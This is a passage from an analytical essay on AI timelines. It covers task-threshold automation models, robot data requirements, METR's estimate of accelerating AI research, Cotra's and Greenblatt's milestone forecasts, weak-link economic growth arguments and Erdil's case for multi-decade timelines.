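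The same problem affects real forecasts. *GATE* can account for robots arriving late by assigning physical tasks very high compute requirements, and no one could refute those numbers while robot models remain small. But the model would then predict that more compute alone brings household robots, and the experiments on scarce robot data give reason to doubt that.

The toy model is too strict in one way, because compute can replace some data, as the scaling law and the experiments with repeated text suggest. If spare compute made each hour of robot data as useful as five, laundry would need 2 × 10^7 hours and would arrive in year 4.8. The true boundary is a curve, which the two requirements approximate with a sharp corner. The example also ignores reliability, touch and the cost of the robot, each of which could be a separate requirement.

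### The price of more thresholds

Each additional requirement is another number to estimate. Giving 3,000 tasks separate requirements for compute and data would take 6,000 estimates, almost all of which would currently be guesses. Modellers avoid this by assuming a shape for the whole distribution of requirements, but each does so differently.

| Model | What sets the thresholds | Data | Physical tasks |
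|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Top requirement and gap, in fixed steps | Not modelled | Excluded |
| *GATE* | Top requirement, gap and initial share, on a straight line | Not modelled | Included, on the same scale |
| Korinek and Suh | An upper limit or an endless tail | Not modelled | In an extension |
| AI Futures Model | Coding measurements and research taste | Assumed to keep pace with algorithms | Excluded |

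Complexity has drawbacks even when every part of a model is sensible. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the original AI Futures Model. One sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last, and changing it could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, argues that time horizons are too loosely defined to determine this parameter's value.

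Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and describes the share of AI research that machines can do with an S-shaped curve:

share automated = σ(v × ln(effective compute ÷ halfway level))

σ is the same kind of curve that Epoch AI uses for benchmark scores, and the halfway level is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The speed of automation, v, determines how widely the thresholds are spread. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. At the low end, going from 50 to 99 per cent takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute. At the high end it takes more than 200 million times as much. So even a deliberately simple model, restricted to one kind of office work, leaves the spread of thresholds uncertain by more than five orders of magnitude. Along with how quickly software improvements get harder to find, this was the uncertainty that affected METR's dates most.

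A simple model is easier to check but isn't necessarily more accurate. Kwa's median forecast for 99 per cent automation was 2032, which already looks late compared with the November forecasts for AI research. Nobody can properly test the model against past data either, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

Using a single threshold doesn't remove the problem, because it amounts to setting the gap to 1, whether or not the model's builder considered that choice. In Davidson's formula, a gap of 1 makes the unit 1 as well, so every task has the same requirement. A gap of 1 is the least supported value, because AI already does some cognitive tasks better than people and fails at others. Davidson's 10^4 may be wrong by a large factor and still be a better guess.

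Adding more compute thresholds would do little to improve forecasts of physical work, though, because a model could still predict when robots will do laundry from the size of the largest training run. It would be more useful to add one data requirement for a broad class of physical tasks and try several values. In the toy model, robots can do laundry in year 2.1 if it requires 10^6 hours of data and in year 10.5 if it requires 10^10, with the same compute in both cases. Nobody yet knows which value is closer for a real household robot, but a forecast that includes the range at least shows the uncertainty.

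## How could uneven progress bring transformative automation sooner?

A robot needs fewer hours of data if its learning algorithm learns more from each hour. AI researchers develop better algorithms, and they work almost entirely on computers. If AI's early progress in language and programming lets it take over that research early, capable robots could arrive sooner.

The argument runs as follows:

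1. AI research is mostly reading, reasoning, programming and running experiments on chips, so AI can automate it while robots are still clumsy.
2. Automated research speeds up AI progress, including the search for better learning algorithms.
3. Better algorithms learn a skill from less data.
4. Robots therefore become capable sooner than the growth of robot data suggests.

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) expects automated research to produce systems that learn new skills with orders of magnitude less data than current ones need. Those skills would include operating robots, mining, electrical engineering and making chips.

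The toy model illustrates the possible effect. In it, AI could run a software project at year 3 but could not do laundry until year 6.3, because that took 10^8 hours of recordings. Suppose AI starts doing research after the software project and by year 4 finds an algorithm that needs a tenth of the data. The largest collection of recordings reaches 10^7 hours at year 4.2, so AI can do laundry about two years earlier. If the algorithm needs only a hundredth of the data, the existing recordings are enough and AI can do laundry at year 4.

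Human learning shows that much more efficient learning is possible, but automated research might not find such an algorithm quickly. Kim and colleagues achieved a fivefold saving for language, which is well short of orders of magnitude.

### Why a wider gap can bring the end closer

Davidson's 2023 model contains a version of this argument, though only for cognitive tasks. If the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap between easy and hard tasks brings full automation sooner. Shortening the time between 20 and 100 per cent automation by two years delays full automation by three years.

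If the compute needed to automate the hardest tasks is fixed, the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks can shrink only if the easy tasks become harder to automate. AI then becomes useful later, so it has less time to help with research and attract investment.

In a simplified example, full automation requires six orders of magnitude more effective compute, which normally grows by one order of magnitude a year. Once AI can do the easy tasks, growth doubles to two orders of magnitude a year.

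| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from easy tasks to full automation | 2 orders | 4 orders |
| Years before AI helps | 4 | 2 |
| Years from easy tasks to full automation | 1 | 2 |
| Full automation | Year 5 | Year 4 |

In general,

years to full automation = (D − g) ÷ r + g ÷ (s × r)

D is the distance to full automation and g is the gap, both in orders of magnitude. Normal yearly growth is r, and s is the factor by which growth speeds up once AI helps. If D stays fixed, widening the gap by one order of magnitude makes crossing it take 1/(s × r) years longer, but full automation arrives (1 − 1/s)/r years sooner. The time saved is s − 1 times the time added to the crossing. In Davidson's trade, full automation arrives three years sooner and the crossing takes two years longer, which implies a speed-up of about 2.5, a little more than the twofold speed-up during the crossing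 in his central case.

The result holds only if the gap widens because the easier tasks need less compute. Suppose that in the narrow case the hard tasks turn out to be eight orders of magnitude away instead of six, while AI still starts to help after four years. The gap is again four orders of magnitude wide, but full automation now takes six years, a year longer than before.

So a forecaster can't infer an earlier date from uneven progress alone. The date depends on whether the easy tasks were easier than expected or the hard ones harder, and language arriving before robotics is some evidence of both. Language models could reason about everyday life long before Moravec thought machines would, while household robots have missed several of the dates he predicted.

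The critics' objection that the gap and the feedback may not be independent applies here too. If whatever widens the gap in the example also cuts the speed-up from 2 to 1.25, full automation takes 5.2 years, slightly longer than with the narrow gap. The wide gap brings full automation sooner only if the speed-up stays above about 1.33, so the argument depends on measuring how much AI speeds up research.

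### How much has AI research sped up?

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

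The public estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR says it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

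METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The AI Futures Project's resulting estimate of a 1.7 times speed-up from AI is above the break-even point in the example, but the bottom of METR's range is not.

Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Readers can't check that finding either, because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also says that a sceptic who looked only at public models could see one jump at Claude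 Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that the internal models rule this out.

None of this evidence measures progress in robotics. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of it involves tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far it applies to messier work. A rising index also doesn't show whether models are learning from less data, as robotics requires. For example, Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast at programming while the hours a robot needs to learn laundry stay the same.

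### Experiments need compute

Researchers have to test new ideas, and tests of training methods use a lot of chips. A million automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for results. Automated research could have plenty of labour but too little compute, the opposite of the problem Moravec imagined for ten people with supercomputers.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how severe this limit is by working backwards from METR's result. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. At Epoch AI's rates of 3.6-fold for compute and threefold for algorithms, algorithms would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

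The next step needs a rule for how labour and experiments combine. Cotra uses a simple one from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, and gives both inputs equal weight:

pace of discovery = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, doubling the pace of progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's final guess is a speed-up of about tenfold, which she compares to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

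Others have made similar conversions but disagree about the rate. A METR note (2026) contains one researcher's guess from July. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and *My picture of the present in AI* give two more.

| Source | Speed-up of human work | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI* | 1.6 times (engineering only) | 1.15 to 1.2 times |
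| METR note, July 2026 | About 3.5 times | 2 times |
| Redwood Research | 4 times | 1.75 times |
| Cotra, November 2026 | About 10 times | 2 times |

The two estimates for a doubling differ by a factor of three, partly because Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. But in every row, AI progress speeds up much less than people's work does. So labour alone does have diminishing returns, as in the objection about compute, but these forecasters already allow for that.

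The objection would be harder to answer in a stricter form. If every discovery took a fixed number of experiments, more labour would achieve nothing once all the chips were in use. METR's result suggests that Anthropic had not reached such a limit by October 2026, unless it gave its researchers a much larger share of its chips. However, the square-root rule is an assumption, and nobody has tested it with a hundred or a thousand times as much labour.

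Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, doubts that it will compound for long. In Patel's (2026) interview, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether better AI can keep improving AI for many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent.

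They also differ on data. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as data inefficiency to "melt away" soon after AI automates research, which would make the shortage of robot data a temporary problem that software can solve. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and if he is right, robotics companies will have to collect much of the data they lack.

### AI research is uneven too

AI research is a collection of tasks with different thresholds, although it appears in the argument as a single task that AI can automate early. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading laboratory into six categories and more than sixty tasks. The category for running systems, for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working and providing a stable service to users.

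Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts under close direction, and at 4 it leads while a person supervises. The team split a task in two wherever they thought AI might automate the parts at very different times, so the length of the list reflects their judgement that research has many thresholds. The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI hopes better versions will let forecasters track the automated share over time.

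Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested models from early 2026 on large projects, with an hour or two of written guidance. On two software projects with easily checked results, they did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. But on an AI research problem that people had already optimised well, they made a few days' to just over a week's progress. The models spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding ideas and deciding which ones to pursue.

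METR found something similar when it gave six models a training program that people had long been making faster. According to The Decoder, each 1 per cent gain had taken people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, mostly spent on ideas that failed. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. METR's very uncertain estimate is that the models stopped being better value than people after spending between $0 and $3,300.

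Greenblatt reports that judgement is improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to carry out long tasks. That matters because the parts AI can't do limit how much it can speed up the whole:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share unaided + share aided ÷ speed-up of that share)

If AI makes 80 per cent of the work a hundred times faster and doesn't speed up the rest, research as a whole goes only 4.8 times faster. A tenfold speed-up is impossible if people still do more than a tenth of the original work unaided. So if Cotra's estimate is right, AI must already help with nearly all of Anthropic's research, including much of the choice of experiments. If it doesn't, either the tenfold figure is too high or labour matters more to discovery than her rule assumes.

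METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR's estimate shows that a large speed-up doesn't require full automation. But the four-step argument requires more than a twofold speed-up if robots are to learn from a hundredth of the data within a few years.

### Six milestones

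Cotra's six milestones, from April 2026, separate these stages by applying three tests to each of two sectors, AI research and AI production. Production means everything physical that AI depends on, including chip factories, the machines inside them and power plants.

A sector reaches adequacy when machines could keep it going at all without people. Farming has not reached it. Yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without machines, but the tractors would sit idle if everyone left. A sector reaches parity when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner only slows the computer down. The figures below are invented and describe a sector that produces 100 units when people and AI work together.

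| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 35 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

In April, Cotra thought that AI research was very close to adequacy and would probably reach it within a couple of years. She expected parity in early 2030, when AI would add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands at work today, and supremacy within another year. She expected parity in production in mid-2032. She thought that once AI could learn physical skills quickly, the remaining work would mainly be installing it in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

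Greenblatt published medians for similar milestones that spring. His industrial milestone is broader than Cotra's. It includes mining, construction, manufacturing and research on energy and materials, and also requires parity in everything relevant to winning a war.

| Milestone | Cotra's median | Greenblatt's median |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
| Parity in the industrial stack | Mid-2032 | Late 2034 |
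| Difference | About 2.5 years | Almost 4 years |

Both forecasters would probably give earlier dates now. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate.

The interval between research and industry matters more here than the dates, and Greenblatt warns that subtracting one median from the other overstates it. For example, suppose research parity takes 2, 5 or 10 years, and industry then takes another 1, 2 or 6, with every combination equally likely. The median interval is 2 years. But the median is 5 years for research and 8 for the total, so subtracting them gives 3. This happens because the long delays are further from their medians than the short ones, which raises the median total above the sum of the two medians.

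The effect can be large. Greenblatt's median dates for research parity and for AI that outperforms top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but his median estimate of the wait between them is about half that, 1.75 years. If the same ratio held for the industrial stack, he would expect it to follow research by a little under two years.

That would be very fast for physical work. Waymo took much longer to expand to other cities, even though its cars already existed. Even if the number of robot recordings grew tenfold a year, there would be only a hundred times as many after two years. Both forecasters are therefore assuming that research changes how robots learn, or how quickly companies can build and deploy them, rather than extrapolating the present trend in robotics.

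Parity also requires less than full automation. People could still do a lot of physical work in 2034 on either forecast, as long as losing AI would hurt industry more than losing its human workers.

### Robots in real time

An automated researcher can read a paper in seconds, but a robot that takes a minute to fold a shirt gets only one practice attempt a minute. Companies can still collect physical data quickly by recording many people at once. If 100,000 people wore cameras at work for 2,000 hours a year, they would record 10^8 hours in six months, which is as many as the laundry example required before any gain from better algorithms. Collecting that data would take a lot of money and organisation, but not many years.

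Some lessons do take calendar time. If a motor wears out after a year, engineers can run a thousand of them side by side and still wait most of a year to find out. Durability is one of the main objections Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, raises in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra about when AI and robots could maintain and expand themselves if every person died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty, and his median is fifty years.

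Lee's example is Starship, whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that carry food along the pavement at four miles an hour. They seemed to work very well when he saw them, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human supervision and thin profits slowed their spread. A humanoid has far more parts to wear out, and he thinks going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, durable machines would take ten to twenty years.

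Cotra replies that the main problem with humanoid robots is their software. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, so better software could suddenly make existing robots useful. That is plausible for robots such as Neo, given what they can do under remote control. But production is still low. If it started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would take about 13 years to reach 100 million a year. Quadrupling annually would cut that to under seven. Better AI would give companies a reason to expand production faster, but they would still have to build the factories.

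Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra expects companies to train AI on chipmaking because chips are so profitable. She also thinks a capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. How long that takes depends on how efficiently the AI learns, because a more efficient learner needs fewer failures.

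Transformative automation may not have to wait for robots that can do all physical work. Lee accepts that AI could one day run an economy by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them cheaply. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because mines, forests and telephone poles are spread around the world and each needs someone nearby. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the physical work.

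## How could the tasks that AI cannot yet do delay transformative automation?

If AI gives the instructions and people carry them out, the economy can produce only as much as those people have time to do. Their work is then a bottleneck task, meaning a task that nobody has automated and that limits total output because other tasks cannot replace it. For example, even if AI made architectural drawings free, people would still have to lay the bricks. Economists disagree about how much work is like this and how strictly it limits output, so their forecasts for the same AI range from slightly faster growth to explosive growth.

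### Output when tasks depend on each other

A production function is a formula that gives total output from the amount of each kind of work. Suppose the economy consists of many equally important tasks and does an amount y of each. A standard function is

output = (average of y^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and unlimited amounts of some of them still leave output finite. At σ = 0.5 the formula is simple:

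output = 1 ÷ (average of 1/y)

If y is 1 for every task, output is 1. If AI then makes a share s of the tasks free and unlimited, 1/y falls to zero for those tasks, so the average of 1/y falls to 1 − s and output rises to 1/(1 − s). Automating half of all tasks therefore only doubles output if the displaced workers stay idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour and output rises to 1/(1 − s)^2, which is a fourfold increase when s is one half.

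For any elasticity below 1, the exponent on 1/(1 − s) is σ/(1 − σ) if workers stay put and 1/(1 − σ) if they all move. Small changes in the elasticity have a large effect:

| Elasticity | Half of tasks free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | 80% free, workers stay | 80% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 2.2 times | 1.2 times | 6 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2 times | 10 times |
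| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times | 125 times | 625 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

In practice, some workers would move to tasks that AI cannot yet do, and others would not. Epoch AI's economic model assumes that workers can move without friction, and *GATE* warns that this may give an aggressive estimate of AI's effects. Recent American data suggest that moving is hard. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) looked at unemployed people from office and professional occupations who found new jobs in 2010–19. Only 19 per cent of them moved to a different kind of work. For managers and professionals the figure was about 10 per cent. But most of these people could still find another desk job, so the figures don't show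 how many would retrain if those jobs disappeared.

### How easily can one task replace another?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1 "weak links". They prefer a value of 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machinery and buildings. Those studies mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, but they include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower than the studies' estimates.

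Their other evidence is the price of computing. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have kept growing. Instead, computing became so cheap that its share shrank, as farming's did when farm work was mechanized.

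Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* treats 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound, taken from studies of how far other goods can replace food, and argues that the true figure for remote and in-person work is well above 1. It cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily graduates and non-graduates replace each other, most of which lie between 1 and 3. It also uses evidence from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9 per cent, and much of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether.

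Neither argument transfers well to AI. Graduates and non-graduates look interchangeable because a graduate can stack shelves if a shop is short of staff, but a language model without a robot cannot. And most people who began working from home in 2020 kept doing the same tasks, while others still staffed the hospitals and warehouses. The pandemic therefore showed that many tasks don't need an office, not that they can replace physical tasks. Epoch AI accepts that this reading is possible, and replies that it would mean AI could do more of the work. That is correct, but if the elasticity of substitution is low, automating a larger share of tasks still gives a finite gain.

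The history of economic growth also favours the weak-links view. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises an essay by Charles Jones, notes that American income per person has grown at about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived in that time without raising the long-run rate. However, none of those inventions could do most of the tasks in an office, so this history is weaker evidence about a technology that can.

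### How much work is physical?

In the best-known estimate, made at the start of the pandemic, Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified every American occupation and found that people could do 37 per cent of jobs entirely from home (*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*). Those jobs pay better than average and account for 46 per cent of wages. Later estimates use hours or tasks instead of jobs. A McKinsey study reported by Robotics and Automation News (2025) sorted working hours into physical and non-physical, and Epoch AI had a language model label individual job tasks.

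| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Job tasks that people can do remotely | 34% |
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs that people can do entirely from home | 37% (46% of wages) |
| Korinek and colleagues | Workers in management, professional, sales and office occupations | 62% |
| McKinsey, in Robotics and Automation News | Hours of non-physical work | About two-thirds |

The estimates differ because a lot of work isn't manual but still can't be done remotely. A primary teacher spends much of the day talking, but has to be in the room. The 62 per cent also includes nurses and surgeons, who are classed as professionals although they work with their hands. So physical work in the narrow sense may be only a third of the total, while work that has to be done in person is closer to two-thirds.

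Many jobs combine remote tasks with tasks that must be done in person. In Epoch AI's data, the five most important tasks can all be done remotely in only about 13 per cent of occupations. An AI system that can do every remote task would therefore change most jobs but fully replace relatively few.

The estimated share of tasks that become free matters about as much as the elasticity. At σ = 0.5, making 34 per cent of tasks free multiplies output by 1.5 to 2.3, while making two-thirds free multiplies it by three to nine.

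### What could cognitive automation add on its own?

Jones and Tonetti start with software, which is about 2 per cent of the American economy. If AI made all of it free and unlimited, output would rise by 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent at 0.3. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work without limit, and that this work accounts for a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by about 19 per cent.

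In that calculation, the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the other tasks and doubled the labour available for them, the same function would give a rise in output of about 48 per cent, with machinery and buildings now scarce as well. In Epoch AI's pessimistic case, where the elasticity is 0.5 and half of the displaced workers move, GDP roughly doubles. In its preferred case, where the elasticity is 10, GDP grows more than tenfold.

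Open Philanthropy's standard for transformative growth was 20 to 30 per cent a year. Growth of 20 per cent for ten years multiplies output by 6.2. Turning the production function round gives the share of tasks that AI would have to make free to achieve that without any other source of growth:

| Elasticity | Workers stay put | All workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 60% |
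| 0.75 | 46% | 37% |

Estimates of the non-physical share range from about 34 to 67 per cent. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, cognitive automation alone cannot meet the standard even if the highest estimate is right. At an elasticity of 0.5, it could meet the standard under the highest estimate, provided that a little over half of the people who lost office jobs did equally useful work elsewhere. A shorter burst of growth is much easier to achieve, because a doubling in four years already amounts to growth of 19 per cent a year.

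Korinek and colleagues model such a burst. They leave out rapid progress in robotics and use an elasticity of 0.5. In their extreme scenario, AI is used in 30 per cent of all tasks by 2030, mostly without a person, and more than doubles productivity in those tasks. The figures below are for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
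| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in office and professional work, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other work, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The paper gives no probabilities for the three scenarios. Growth of 15.4 per cent would be more than three times the fastest rate of the 1990s boom, and most people would surely call it transformative. But it is below 20 per cent, and it occurs while AI is still spreading through cognitive work. Once AI has taken over that work, growth has to come from elsewhere. The model also gives AI-assisted research very little effect by 2030, because research needs physical work too, though its builders say they have probably underestimated this feedback.

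Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. If machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

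Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links of this kind in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Bayesian Investor (2026) replies to Jones in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* that automation will come sooner than even in the fast version, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

The slow version depends on uncertain measurements. To measure how quickly firms had automated, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". Their central estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American business. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that take people the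 most labour, citing Moravec's paradox, which nobody has properly tested.

### Ability ahead of economic effect

If weak links matter, AI should get much better at particular tasks before finished products or GDP change much. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly fits this prediction.

Experts designed OpenAI's GDPval benchmark at great expense, using realistic tasks from many occupations. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on it shortly after the benchmark's release, while AI's measured effect on the economy stayed small. A test that software can run often has to use tasks with clear instructions and a definite end, but jobs include plenty of work that has neither.

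For the essay, an Epoch AI researcher gave AI systems three tasks from the job in early 2026. Claude rebuilt an interactive economic model as an attractive website that produced the wrong numbers. It also wrote an article with so many small errors that starting again was easier. When asked to move a finished article to the newsletter's website, Claude struggled to copy and paste, and ChatGPT invented the footnotes. Models have improved a great deal since then. The essay's more lasting point is that a job's bottleneck moves. If AI writes better questions for a podcast, the scarce skill becomes listening to the guest and asking a good follow-up.

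The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whole jobs because it uses real freelance projects. An AI agent gets the same brief and files that the professional had, and a project counts as completed only if a client could accept the result as the commissioned work.

This kind of scoring makes progress look slow and then sudden. If every project had ten steps and failed when any step failed, the best score in October 2025, 2.5 per cent, would mean that the agent got each step right 69 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 per cent in November 2026 would mean that it got each step right 92 per cent of the time. A moderate improvement in each step can therefore multiply the number of finished projects by sixteen.

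Economic effects may lag behind even this score. A client who doesn't know which four projects in ten will succeed has to check all of them, and checking an architectural drawing or an animation takes some of the skill the client hoped not to pay for. The index also doesn't measure whether AI can win clients or work out what they want, because each project starts with an existing brief.

Programming is a clear example of AI raising activity more than output. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

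A weak-link calculation can reproduce those figures. If writing code takes 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.3

On the same assumption that coding makes up 36 per cent of the work, free and instant code would raise releases by only 56 per cent. That share was chosen to fit the data, so it doesn't prove that testing, design and approval held the programmers back. The programmers may have written more code that was less useful, or firms may not yet have reorganised around the new tools. The flat downloads point to a bottleneck outside the firm, because users have limited time for new software.

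### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave the fullest argument that bottlenecks would delay the automation of even remote work. In April 2025, Erdil's median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, and he put the chance of it happening within ten years at roughly 30 per cent.

Much of the argument depends on how fast AI revenue grows. Erdil estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year for work they could do remotely, and he treated AI revenue of that size as the sign that AI had automated this work. Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years if its recent growth continued. But Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has grown far more slowly since. In his central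 projection, the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent with every doubling of revenue.

Erdil also expected AI's cost advantage to shrink as it took on harder work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, perhaps a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research. To do all remote work, AI might therefore need as much computing power as the brains it replaces. He calculated that spending $10 trillion a year on data centres would provide 10^26 FLOP per second in 20 years' time, about ten times the total for all human brains. This applies Moravec's comparison to the world's population instead of one person.

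Revenue growth in 2026 counts against the revenue argument. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700 per cent over six months, which is eightfold a year. In July the two companies were on course for combined annualised revenue of over $200 billion by December. Revenue would then have to double about 6.6 more times to reach $20 trillion.

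| Assumption about growth after December 2026 | Revenue reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| Eightfold a year, no slowdown | Early 2029 |
| Eightfold a year at first, slowing by 30% with each doubling | About 2034–2036 |
| Doubling every year, no slowdown | 2033 |
| Doubling every year at first, slowing by 30% with each doubling | About 2050 or later |

If it starts from the growth of early 2026, Erdil's rule for the slowdown gives a date in the mid-2030s, a decade before his median. The date from his compute argument moves by a similar amount. He estimated that the world's Nvidia data-centre chips had a combined capacity of 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second in late 2024. If that triples every year, the rate Wiblin gives for the world's available compute, it reaches 10^26 FLOP per second in early 2034.

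Both recalculations start from a boom measured over a few months, but Erdil's main claim was that booms end. Revenue is also an imperfect sign of automation. If AI does the work much more cheaply than people did, it could automate all remote work without ever earning $20 trillion, just as computers spread while their share of income fell.

Erdil was more clearly wrong about the value of a chip. In early 2025, AI companies earned about $10,000 a year for each Nvidia H100 chip's worth of computing power. That figure had not risen since ChatGPT's release, and he saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase. Revenue has since grown much faster than computing power, and the price of renting an H100 rose by half in the months after December 2025, even though newer chips are far better. But the price rise supports his view that compute would be a bottleneck for agents.

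Erdil's doubts about messy work have held up better, since the best agent still fails at most freelance projects. But he now gives earlier dates. In 2026, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation, which includes remote work and everything else.

### Forecasts with different end points

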